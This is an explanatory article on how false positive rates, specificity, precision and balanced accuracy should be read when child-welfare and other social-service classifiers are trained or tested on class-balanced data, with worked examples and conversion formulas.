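# Reading false positive rates, false negative rates and specificity when social-service classifiers are trained or tested on class-balanced data

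## The four kinds of prediction, the base rate, and what it means to balance a dataset

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. To build one, a researcher gives a learning algorithm a set of past cases and their outcomes, and the algorithm fits a model that relates them. The researcher then runs the model on other past cases, not used in the fitting, and counts the mistakes. Public agencies use such models to help decide which allegations of child maltreatment to investigate and to estimate who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time. In many of these tasks, one outcome is far more common than the other, and researchers often even up the numbers before they train or test the model. They call this balancing, and it affects what the published error rates mean.

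A typical task is to predict from case records whether a child in care will return to their birth parents, which social workers call reunification. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, tried this with records from 277 families at one agency in the American Midwest. The records held caseworkers' notes and scores from two risk questionnaires, one for parents and one for caseworkers. The researchers labeled each outcome "reunified" or "not reunified", and the second label covered adoption, guardianship, independent living and a few undecided plans. More than 80% of the cases ended in reunification.

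That last figure is the base rate, usually written π, which is the share of real cases that have the outcome the model is supposed to predict. It describes a particular caseload and can be very different in another. Across the United States, 77,745 of the 169,927 children who left foster care in fiscal year 2025, or 46%, went back to their families, according to preliminary federal figures in the Children's Bureau's *AFCARS Dashboard*. The gap between this and the Midwestern figure is not very surprising, because the Midwestern records came from a team whose whole job was to help parents get their children back, and they count families where the federal figures count children. Base rates also change over time. Child Trends' *Almost Half of U.S. Children Who Exited Foster Care in 2024* (2026) puts the national share at 51% in 2014 and 47% in 2024. They also depend on the length of follow-up.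 Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, points out that studies of re-arrest have no standard follow-up period and no standard list of events to count, which makes their base rates hard to compare.

### The two-by-two table

In a hypothetical example, an agency runs a model on 100 closed cases, 80 of which ended in reunification. We call reunification the positive class, as Moon and colleagues do. "Positive" means the outcome the model is meant to detect, whether or not that outcome is good. Each case falls into one of four cells.

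| | Model predicts "reunified" | Model predicts "not reunified" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child went home | 72 true positives (TP) | 8 false negatives (FN) | 80 |
| Child did not go home | 12 false positives (FP) | 8 true negatives (TN) | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The first word of each name indicates whether the model's prediction was right, and the second is the prediction itself. Researchers call the table a confusion matrix. The layout varies (some put the predictions in the rows, some put the negatives first), so it helps to check the labels before reading off a number.

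All the common measures come from these four counts. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) lists most of these measures with their formulas.

| Measure | Formula | In words | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | (TP + FN) / all cases | Share of all the children who went home | 80% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | Share of all predictions that were right | 80% |
| True positive rate (recall, sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | Of the children who went home, the share the model predicted would | 90% |
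| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | Of the children who went home, the share the model predicted would not | 10% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Of the children who did not go home, the share the model predicted would | 60% |
| Specificity | TN / (FP + TN) | Of the children who did not go home, the share the model predicted would not | 40% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Of the children the model predicted would go home, the share who did | 86% |
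| Youden's J | True positive rate − false positive rate | How much likelier a "reunified" prediction is for a child who went home than for one who did not | 0.30 |

In the table, the false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate, and the false positive rate is 1 minus specificity. Reporting both rates in either pair therefore adds no information.

The denominators are the most important part of the table. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of children who did not go home, a group nobody can identify until the case closes. A caseworker looking at a "reunified" prediction wants to know instead how often such predictions turn out wrong. That is FP / (TP + FP), which Carey and Wu list as the false discovery rate. In the example, the same 12 mistakes give a false positive rate of 60% and a false discovery rate of 14%.

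Accuracy doesn't show whether a model does better than giving every case the same answer. The model above is right 80 times in 100. A one-outcome predictor, which always gives the same answer, would also be right 80 times in 100 if that answer were "reunified". Its false negative rate would be 0, its false positive rate 100%, its specificity 0 and its J 0, because it ignores the case. The model in the table does a little better, with a J of 0.30, although its accuracy is the same.

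Most classifiers produce a score, often a probability, and the researcher picks a threshold above which a case counts as positive. Raising the threshold leaves fewer true positives and fewer false positives, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate both fall, while precision tends to rise. *Boost recall in QSO selection from highly imbalanced photometric datasets* (2023), a paper about finding quasars in sky surveys, describes this pattern. Any pair of error rates therefore applies to one threshold. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarises how well the scores rank positives above negatives. Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5. Moon and colleagues set the threshold for their random forests, one of the two types of model they trained, at 0.5, a common default. *Bayesian analysis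 of the prevalence bias* (2021) describes 0.5 as adequate for a population in which both outcomes are equally common. For other populations, someone has to choose the threshold, and Russell thinks data cannot determine the choice because it depends on which mistake an organisation thinks is worse.

### Which outcome is "positive"

Mathematically, either outcome can be the positive class. Swapping them turns every true positive into a true negative and every false positive into a false negative, and vice versa. For example, if a model predicts that a child will go home but the child stays in care, the error is a false positive when reunification is the positive class and a false negative when staying in care is.

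Making "not reunified" the positive class changes the reported rates even though the model stays the same. In the 100 invented cases, the false positive rate falls from 60% to 10%, specificity rises from 40% to 90%, recall falls from 90% to 40%, and precision falls from 86% to 50%. The base rate becomes 20%, while accuracy and J don't change.

Some summary scores also depend on which class is called positive. F1, which combines precision and recall, ignores true negatives. *Extending F1 metric, probabilistic approach* (2022) works through a case with 9,950 positives and 50 negatives in which F1 is 0.95, although only 45 of the model's 1,040 negative predictions are right. Swapping the labels lowers F1 to about 0.08 but leaves the four other scores in that comparison, including a version of Youden's J, unchanged.

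Papers differ in which outcome they call positive. Work on unbalanced data usually gives that label to the rarer outcome, and *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) states this assumption explicitly. Russell, writing about courts and probation, treats re-arrest as positive, so a false positive can mean unnecessary detention or supervision for someone who would have stayed out of trouble. A false negative is someone the system left alone who went on to do harm. Moon and colleagues instead treat the more common, hopeful outcome, a child going home, as positive. A high false positive rate in their study therefore means that the model wrongly predicted that many of the children who did not go home would do so. Readers who apply Russell's sense of "false positive" will get these results backwards. It is safest to restate each rate as a sentence about children before comparing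 it with anything.

### Why and how researchers balance data

Many learning algorithms keep the total number of errors small. If one outcome is rare, that total can be small even when an algorithm gets nearly all the rare cases wrong. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2011; first published in a journal in 2002) gives the standard illustration. In a typical mammogram dataset, 98% of the pixels are normal, so a rule that labels every pixel normal is 98% accurate and finds no cancer. Moon and colleagues gave much the same reason for balancing their data. They said that with few cases that did not end in reunification, a model may fail to learn what those cases have in common.

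There are four usual remedies, and the first three are forms of resampling, which means changing the mix of cases.

Dropping cases of the common class is the simplest way to balance a dataset, but it wastes data, and social-service datasets tend to be small already. Balancing the 100 invented cases this way would leave 40.

Copying cases of the rare class keeps all the data but adds no new information. Chawla and colleagues found that a decision tree trained on many copies draws small, tight regions around the few original cases, in effect memorising them.

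SMOTE, the method they proposed instead, creates synthetic cases. It takes a real case of the rare class, x_i, picks one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, x_j (the original version chooses among five), and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

If one family that was not reunified scored 3 on a questionnaire, its neighbour scored 5 and λ came out at 0.25, the synthetic family would score 3.5. This synthetic family is meant to resemble families that could exist, and to help the model learn a broader region for the rare class than it would from copies. Chawla and colleagues also provided a variant for records that mix numbers with categories.

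Class weights change how much each mistake counts during training without changing the cases themselves. Russell explains that *sklearn*, a widely used software package, gives every class a weight of 1 by default, while its "balanced" setting makes the weights inversely proportional to how common each class is. With 80 cases of one kind and 20 of the other, that setting makes a mistake on the rarer kind count four times as much. Russell adds that keeping the default is also a decision about which errors matter.

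### Three procedures that papers call "balanced"

A study needs a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, on which the researcher measures its performance. A natural test set contains real cases, with each outcome as common as it is in the caseload. A balanced test set contains equal numbers of both outcomes. Papers use the phrase "we balanced the data" for any of the following, which have quite different consequences.

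| What the researcher balances | What the test set holds | Numbers at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only the training data, after the split | Real cases in their real proportions | Predicted probabilities |
| All the data, before the split | Equal classes and, after copying or SMOTE, relatives of the training cases | Every measure, including the error rates and AUC |
| Only the test data | Equal classes | Accuracy and precision |

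Balancing only the training data changes the model. Its error rates will usually differ from those of a model trained on the original mix, but the test set still measures them fairly. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs, suffers. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) conclude that resampling damages it in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey of SMOTE and its uses. A "70% chance of reunification" from such a model may therefore not mean 70%, even where the measured error rates are sound. Class weights are also a form of training-only balancing, since they act only during training.

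Balancing the whole dataset before splitting it is the serious mistake, at least when it involves copying cases or using SMOTE. A synthetic case in the training set may have a parent in the test set, or the other way round, so the model is tested partly on information it was trained on. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* by generating 10,000 random points and labelling a random 10% of them positive, so that there was nothing to learn. The AUC was 0.48, about what guessing gives, when they applied SMOTE after the split, and 0.95 when they applied it before. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE resample the whole dataset before splitting it.

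*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a customer-records benchmark, argues that whether to balance before or after the split is a separate choice from how to balance. Dropping common cases before the split creates no copies and no synthetic cases derived from existing ones, so it does not leak test cases into training that way, but it leaves a small, balanced test set. Vandewiele and colleagues criticise this approach because the small size makes the results much more variable and the balanced test set lacks the imbalance present in actual use.

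Balancing only the test data often has a practical motive. If an outcome occurs once in 10,000 cases, a natural test set needs about 10,000 labelled negatives for every positive, which is more than most projects can label. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends keeping the test set as close to the real mix as possible, and warns that precision for a rare class looks too high when that class is more common in the test set than in the real world. For a common positive class, such as reunification in the Midwestern caseload, balancing makes precision look too low. The true and false positive rates do not depend on the mix if the test cases are real and a fair sample of each class. A reader can then combine these rates with the base rate to calculate precision for a real caseload.

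Readers can't tell from the word "balanced" alone which procedure a study followed. According to their methods section, Moon and colleagues split the cases 7 to 3, then used SMOTE to bring the training portion to 500 cases of each outcome, so the test cases kept their natural mix. Their captions, however, describe the results as coming from "a balanced dataset", which a reader could easily take to mean a balanced test set.

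## What error rates from a balanced test set say about a real caseload

A balanced test set made of real cases can give reliable true and false positive rates, but readers have to recalculate precision for the real base rate. The calculation takes one line, and the result often differs greatly from the published precision.

Balancing a test set leaves the error rates about the same because each rate is a share of a single true class. Suppose a researcher has 80 positives and 20 negatives and keeps a random 20 of the positives. The true positives and false negatives both shrink to about a quarter, so the share of positives that the model got right stays about the same. Chance may shift that share slightly, but in no particular direction. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*, gives a formal test of whether any score changes when all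 the counts in one true class are multiplied by the same number. The average of the two classes' recalls stays the same, but accuracy and the usual averages of precision and F1 can change.

### From two error rates to a caseload

Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. A share π of the caseload is positive and a share 1 − π is negative, so the four cells of the two-by-two table, as shares of all cases, are:

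| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| Actually positive | π·TPR | π·(1 − TPR) |
| Actually negative | (1 − π)·FPR | (1 − π)·(1 − FPR) |

Accuracy adds the two cells in which the prediction is right:

accuracy = π·TPR + (1 − π)·(1 − FPR)

Precision divides the true positives by everything in the "predicted positive" column:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

This is Bayes' theorem, and psychologists use the same formula to get from a test score to a diagnosis, as Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, explains. The same table gives the negative predictive value, which is the share of negative predictions that are correct, and F1:

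negative predictive value = (1 − π)·(1 − FPR) / ((1 − π)·(1 − FPR) + π·(1 − TPR))

F1 = 2π·TPR / (π + π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

A hypothetical tool for flagging families in which a child will be harmed has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20. Its developers test it on 100 positive and 100 negative cases. An agency then runs it on 10,000 families, 5% of whom are positive.

| | Balanced test set | Real caseload |
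|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 400 |
| False negatives | 20 | 100 |
| False positives | 20 | 1,900 |
| True negatives | 80 | 7,600 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 17% |
| Negative predictive value | 80% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The tool's error rates are the same in both columns, but the share of flags that are correct falls from four in five in the test to about one in six in use. This is because the real caseload has 19 negative families for every positive one, and the tool wrongly flags a fifth of the 9,500 negative families, or 1,900.

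Accuracy stays at 80% here only because the tool is equally accurate on both classes. The hypothetical reunification model in the previous section has a TPR of 90% and a specificity of 40%, so its accuracy depends on the class mix. Its accuracy was 80% in a caseload where 80% of children went home, and would be 65% on a balanced test set. Its precision would fall from 86% to 60%, while its negative predictive value would rise from 50% to 80%.

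Some papers report only counts. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* gives an equivalent correction for counts. It multiplies the true positives by the real base rate divided by the test set's base rate, multiplies the false positives by the corresponding ratio for negatives, and then recomputes precision. For the invented tool, 80 true positives become 8 and 20 false positives become 38, so precision is again 17% (8 out of 46).

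When a paper is vague about its test set, readers can also solve the accuracy formula for the set's base rate, which is (accuracy − specificity) / (TPR − specificity). For the reunification model, this gives (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.80, so the test set cannot have been balanced. This method fails when the TPR and specificity are equal, and rounding makes it unreliable when they are close.

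### How much the base rate matters in practice

Munro (2019), in *Predictive analytics in child protection*, works through a similar example with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If 10 families in 100 are abusive, the instrument flags 27 and is right about 9 of them, a precision of 33%. If 40 in 100 are abusive, it flags 48 and is right about 36, a precision of 75%. Munro argues that screening the general population is therefore much harder than screening families already known to child protection agencies.

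Invented examples like these show only that the formula is consistent. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked it against real data from a very different field. They took a detector that scans stock-index futures prices for sudden moves and treats each one as a sign of an economic announcement. Official calendars then revealed which announcements had really happened. The researchers ran the detector on three sets of candidate dates:

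| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs figures) | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation figures) | about 10% | 18% |

Someone who validated the detector on the first two sets and averaged the results would have expected a precision of 95.5% on the third, but the formula gives 17.7%. The Federal Reserve dates contained no negatives, so they could not be used to estimate the false positive rate.

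However, the match is close partly because Huang and colleagues used each set's own true positive rate. Their counts imply that this rate was 90% for the Federal Reserve dates but only about two thirds for the other two sets. Applying the 90% rate to the third set would have given a precision of about 23%. That is still much nearer to 18% than 95.5% is, but the difference shows that a true positive rate may also change from one population to another.

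The base rate can change which of two models looks better. In a comparison of programs that detect AI-generated images, *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that a combination of several detectors has a false positive rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. If 1% of images are synthetic, precision is 13% for the combination and 57% for the single detector, which reverses the practical conclusion from the main results. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* shows that the ranking of two classifiers can also change on F1 and on the area under the precision-recall curve. It warns that researchers could pick the mix of classes that favours their own method. F1 scores from test sets with different class balances are therefore not comparable, even for the same task.

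### Predictors that ignore the case

The same formulas give the scores of a predictor that assigns every case the same outcome. The table compares a balanced test set with a caseload in which 5% of cases are positive.

| | Always "negative", balanced | Always "negative", 5% positive | Always "positive", balanced | Always "positive", 5% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
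| True positive rate | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On balanced data neither answer is more common, so a predictor that always gives the same answer drops to 50% accuracy, which shows that it can't tell the classes apart. J is zero in every column. F1 is less helpful because always answering "positive" scores 0.67 on balanced data and would score 0.89 in a caseload where 80% of cases are positive.

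The table also shows why one error rate is not enough to judge a classifier. A classifier that never predicts the positive class has a specificity of 100%, and one that always predicts it has a sensitivity of 100%. Real tests sometimes come close to these extremes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes a medical test with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. Despite its high sensitivity, the test comes back positive for 84% of the people without the condition, and its J is 0.14.

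Psychologists met the problem long before machine learning. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that readers could seldom check this because base rates were "virtually never reported". According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed that colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as if it were its predictive accuracy, which is the mistake of reading a true positive rate as precision.

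When the positive class is the rarer one, a model meets their standard only if its precision exceeds 50%. Always answering "negative" has an accuracy of 1 − π, and a model beats that only if π·TPR is larger than (1 − π)·FPR, which means its true positives must outnumber its false positives. The invented tool meets the standard when the base rate is above 20%. At 5%, its accuracy is 80%, against 95% for always answering "negative". The mammography data that motivated SMOTE provide a real case. Intharah and colleagues note that a decision tree was about 97% accurate on them, while always predicting the common class was 97.68% accurate.

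The invented tool still has some value. It finds 400 of the 500 children who will be harmed, while the predictor that beats it on accuracy finds none. Few agencies would count every error equally, as Meehl and Rosen's standard does.

A fairer comparison is with random flagging at the same rate. The tool flags 2,300 of the 10,000 families, or 23%. Flagging 23% of families at random would give a TPR and an FPR of 23% each, find 115 of the 500, and have a precision of 5%, the base rate. The tool finds 400 with a precision of 17%, about three and a half times as many for the same number of flags. Its accuracy is 80%, compared with 74% for random flagging. In general, the gap in accuracy is 2π(1 − π)·J, where π is the base rate and J is TPR minus FPR. For a given J, the gap is largest when the classes are balanced and shrinks towards zero as one outcome becomes rare, so a useful model and a useless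 one can have nearly the same accuracy on natural data.

### Youden's J and balanced accuracy

Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, wanted one number for rating imperfect medical tests and a way to decide whether two tests really differ. His index, J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR) and runs from −1 to 1 (Weisstein, *Youden's J Statistic*). A negative J means that the model would do better with its answers reversed.

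Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Putting π = ½ into the accuracy formula gives

½·TPR + ½·(1 − FPR) = (1 + J) / 2

so balanced accuracy is the accuracy a model would have if both outcomes were equally common. On a balanced test set it is the ordinary accuracy. On a natural test set a researcher can compute it from the two error rates without discarding a single case. Opitz describes it as the chance of a correct prediction for a case drawn from a randomly chosen class, and any predictor that ignores the case scores 50%. The scale can mislead people who read it as a school mark. The reunification model's balanced accuracy of 65% corresponds to a J of only 0.30.

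J also determines how much the share of flagged cases changes with the base rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the people and programs that label language model output, for instance as safe or unsafe, reveal differences between models. If π is the true share of positive cases, such a judge labels a share π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR as positive, which rearranges to FPR + J·π. The labelled share therefore rises by J percentage points for each one-point rise in the true share. The invented tool flags 23% of families at a base rate of 5%, and would flag 26% at a base rate of 10%. If its J were zero, it would flag the same share of families however many children were in danger.

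For this purpose Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy over accuracy, precision and F1. An agency that has to act on each flag has a different purpose, and J hides things it needs to know. *Binary diagnostic tests* points out that a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has the same J as one with the two figures swapped. Their consequences in a caseload with a 5% base rate are quite different, as this table shows, with the invented tool in the middle row:

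| TPR | FPR | J | Balanced accuracy | Precision, balanced test set | Precision, 5% base rate | Families flagged per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 80% | 75% | 14% | 3,300 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 80% | 80% | 17% | 2,300 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 80% | 88% | 27% | 1,300 |

An agency with enough staff for 1,500 visits could use only the last of these without adjustment. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which is about software for spotting early cancer in the oesophagus, makes the same objection: balanced accuracy can overstate clinical usefulness, because even a low false positive rate may produce an unmanageable number of false alarms when the disease is rare.

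Ranking models by J also implicitly weights the two kinds of error. One more true positive raises J by 1 divided by the number of positives, and one more false positive lowers it by 1 divided by the number of negatives. At a 5% base rate, one more true positive therefore offsets 19 more false positives. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, doubts that a ratio fixed by the prevalence of a disease reflects what the decision maker wants.

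In an example from Collot and colleagues, two judges label 1,000 cases, of which 200 are positive. Judge A finds 50 of the positives and makes 20 false alarms. Judge B finds 40 and makes no false alarms, for a specificity of 100% and a recall of 20%. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for A, at 61% against 60%, while ordinary accuracy is slightly higher for B. Many people would choose B if a positive label led to a child's removal from home, but A might be better if it led to the offer of a parenting class. Neither score can settle that choice, and anyone who has both error rates and the base rate can see it more clearly without the scores.

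### The case for balanced test sets

Given how misleading precision on a balanced test set can be, it is tempting to insist on natural test sets everywhere. For rare outcomes this can be a poor use of money. Suppose an agency can afford to have experts review 200 case files, and the base rate is 5%. With the invented tool's rates, the usual approximation for 95% margins of error gives:

| 200 files | Positives | Negatives | Margin on the TPR | Margin on the FPR |
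|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 10 | 190 | ±25 points | ±6 points |
| Balanced | 100 | 100 | ±8 points | ±8 points |

The balanced set gives a slightly less accurate estimate of the false positive rate than a random sample of the same size, but a much more accurate estimate of the true positive rate. A random sample would need about 2,000 files to include 100 positives.

In an established medical version of this design, researchers start with a defined group of patients suspected of having a disease, keep all or most of those who turn out to have it, and sample from the rest. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* tested this approach on patients suspected of having deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. Averaged over 100 simulated samples, the accuracy estimates were similar to those from the full group, and they varied less when the samples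 included more patients without the disease. Because the researchers knew the size of the full group, they could also recover the probability that a patient had the disease. The design suits rare conditions and test results that are expensive to collect.

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* goes further and argues against trimming a test set to match the real mix. In its example, a neural network is used to find agamas, a kind of lizard, in a large image collection where about one picture in a thousand shows one. The researchers wanted to know the model's precision if the share were one in a hundred. They could discard most of the pictures without agamas, or keep everything and apply the formula. When they created 30 random subsets of about 5,000 pictures each by discarding, the results varied considerably among them. Keeping all the data avoids this extra variation.

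An even split is not always best, though. Precision depends on the ratio of the FPR to the TPR, so the relative error in each rate matters more than the error in percentage points. With 100 negatives, the invented tool's FPR could plausibly range from 12% to 28%. Even if its TPR were known exactly, its precision at a 5% base rate could then range from 26% down to 13%. Adding negative files to the test set would therefore improve the precision estimate more than adding positive ones.

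This problem is severe for tools with very few false positives. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* notes that at an FPR of 0.1%, even 10,000 negatives yield only about 10 false positives, so a few more or fewer change the estimate a lot. Balanced test sets in social services are far smaller. A tool with a true FPR of 3% would produce no false positives on 100 negatives about one time in 20, and its developers could then report 100% specificity and precision. If its TPR were 80%, its actual precision at a 5% base rate would be 58%.

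### What has to be true for the conversion to work

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) formally states the main assumption that, among cases with the same outcome, the distribution of case characteristics must be the same in the test set and in the population of interest. Only the mix of outcomes may differ.

The test cases have to be real, because a model's performance on synthetic positives doesn't show how well it would perform on real families. The formulas also can't correct for the leakage caused by copying or synthesising cases before splitting the data into training and test sets.

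For error rates from a balanced test set to apply to a real caseload, the cases in each class have to be selected at random. Cases from the more common class can be dropped by lottery, but dropping those with incomplete files would distort the error rates unless incomplete files are no harder to classify. That seems unlikely, because gaps in a file often reflect a chaotic case.

The agency needs to know the base rate for the population in which it will use the tool, with the same definition of the outcome and the same follow-up period. A balanced test set contains no information about this rate, so it must come from the register the cases were drawn from or from another source. An overall base rate may also hide differences between groups. Russell cites a study in which the base rate for one youth risk assessment in Virginia was 19.9% for White youth and 33.0% for Black youth. If the invented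 tool had identical error rates in both groups, its precision would be 50% for White youth and 66% for Black youth. Russell found that many validation studies do not report base rates by race.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the test set has the same mix of easy and hard cases as the caseload. Researchers who collect positives and negatives separately tend to choose clear examples of each. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the result in medicine as comparing "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. It cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies, in which such designs overestimated test performance about threefold compared with studies that recruited patients as a single group. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues say in *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies* that worry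 about this bias is why the design is not recommended beyond the earliest evaluations. They still had to use it in a study of school hearing screening because hearing loss was so rare.

Suppose half of the negative families have no obvious problems, and the invented tool wrongly flags 5% of them. The other half are poor, isolated or already known to the agency, and the tool wrongly flags 35% of them. The overall FPR is 20%, as before. A researcher who drew all the negatives from the first group would measure an FPR of 5%. Even with the correct formula and base rate, they would then predict a precision of 46%, when the true figure is still 17%.

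The bias is not always large. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a pooled analysis of studies of a genetic test, found that leaving out the four studies with separately recruited controls barely changed the overall results. But only five studies remained, and the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so a moderate bias could easily have gone undetected. The choice of controls may also affect a laboratory test for a bacterium less than it affects a prediction about family life.

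Error rates may not hold in a new setting, even when the sampling is careful. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating sensitivity and specificity as stable "for all intents and purposes", though it notes that they can vary with prevalence in practice. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports simulations that define disease by a cut-off on a continuous scale and shift the whole population along that scale. Sensitivity and specificity then vary by as much as 30%. When the disease becomes less common, specificity rises and sensitivity falls, because a smaller share of healthy people are just below the cut-off and a larger share of sick people are just above it.

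Risk to a child is also a matter of degree, so something similar probably happens in child welfare. If a tool were tested on families already under investigation and then applied to every newborn, the base rate would be much lower, and the tool's two error rates would probably shift as well. It might wrongly flag a smaller share of safe families than it did in the test, and miss a larger share of dangerous ones.

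The conversion is therefore most reliable within one agency, when researchers draw both classes at random from the same recent records, and is only a rough guide between agencies. If the hypothetical reunification model were moved from a caseload where 80% of children go home to one with the national figure of 46%, its precision would fall from 86% to 56%, provided that its error rates stayed the same. Those rates might change because the two caseloads would contain different kinds of families, so the new agency would need to test the model on its own cases.

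## How balanced training changes a classifier, and why it can still give every case the same answer

Balancing the training set changes the model's scores, while balancing the test set does not change the model. If the researcher balanced the training set by dropping or copying cases at random, the size of the change depends only on the base rate.

### How balancing shifts the scores

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9. For a case with record x and true probability p, Bayes' theorem gives

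p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × L(x)

where L(x) is how many times as common that record is among positives as among negatives. Random resampling changes only the first factor, which is 1 in a 50/50 mix. L(x) stays the same because a random sample of the negatives contains each kind of record in about the same proportion as before. If a model fits the balanced mix well, its score s therefore satisfies

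s / (1 − s) = L(x) = p / (1 − p) × (1 − π) / π

Balancing multiplies the odds by (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. At a base rate of 5%, the multiplier is 19. For a family with a true risk of 10%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 19/9, or about 2.1, which gives a model score of 68%. Class weights have the same effect in principle, since giving a positive case a weight of 19 is equivalent to including it 19 times.

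| True probability | Score after balancing, base rate 5% | Score after balancing, base rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 68% | 3% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 50% | 95% | 20% |
| 80% | 99% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 69% |

Balanced training lowers the scores when the positive class is the common one. In a caseload where 80% of children are reunified with their families, a child with a 70% chance of being reunified gets a score of 37%. A model with a threshold of 0.5 therefore predicts "not reunified" for a child who will probably be reunified.

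The score is 0.5 exactly when p equals π. A threshold of 0.5 on the balanced scores is therefore a threshold of π on the true risk, and the model predicts "positive" for anyone whose risk is above average. This may be a sensible rule, but it is a choice about costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold that minimises expected cost. If correct predictions cost nothing, it is

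p* = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

A threshold of 5% is right if missing a child is 19 times as bad as making a needless visit. Ranking models by Youden's J gives the two errors the same 19-to-1 weighting when the base rate is 5%.

Elkan also shows how much to resample to get a different threshold, p*. If the learning algorithm has a built-in threshold of 0.5, the researcher should multiply the number of negatives by p*/(1 − p*). An agency that thinks a missed child is four times as bad as a needless visit wants a threshold of 0.2, so it should keep a quarter of its negatives. With 500 positives and 9,500 negatives, that leaves 2,375 negatives. Full balance would leave 500 and flag many more families than the agency wants.

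After proving this, Elkan recommends against resampling for the two kinds of method the paper examines. Bayesian classifiers model each class separately, so changing the mix of classes changes only their estimate of the base rate. Decision trees end up with much the same splits whatever the mix, and Elkan proves that for one splitting criterion the splits do not change at all. It is simpler to train on the data as they are and move the threshold.

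### Recovering the real risk

Someone who has only a model trained on balanced data can reverse the shift:

p = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − s))

With π = 0.05, a score of 68% becomes 10% again. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the general formula for any number of classes and any training mix. It multiplies each class's score by the ratio of the class's new share to its share in the training data, then rescales the results to sum to one.

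In their experiment, they trained a neural network on 1,000 artificial cases, half from each class, and tested it on sets with other class proportions. When one class made up 10% of the test cases, the uncorrected network was right 90.1% of the time, barely better than the 90% it would have scored by always naming the common class. Correcting the scores with the true base rate raised its accuracy to 94.0%.

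Saerens and colleagues also provide a method for users who don't know the new base rate. It starts with the base rate in the training data, corrects every score on the new cases, takes the average corrected score as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In the same test, accuracy reached 93.6%, almost as good, but the estimated base rate was 14.7% when the true rate was 10%. An error that large matters for a rare outcome, so an agency that can count outcomes in its own closed cases should use that count.

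The correction keeps the cases in the same order, so it does not change AUC, but it does change which threshold makes sense. Applying a threshold of 0.05 to the corrected scores gives the same predictions as applying 0.5 to the uncorrected ones. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 after correcting the scores undoes the effect of the balancing, and the classifier will probably assign nearly every case to the common outcome.

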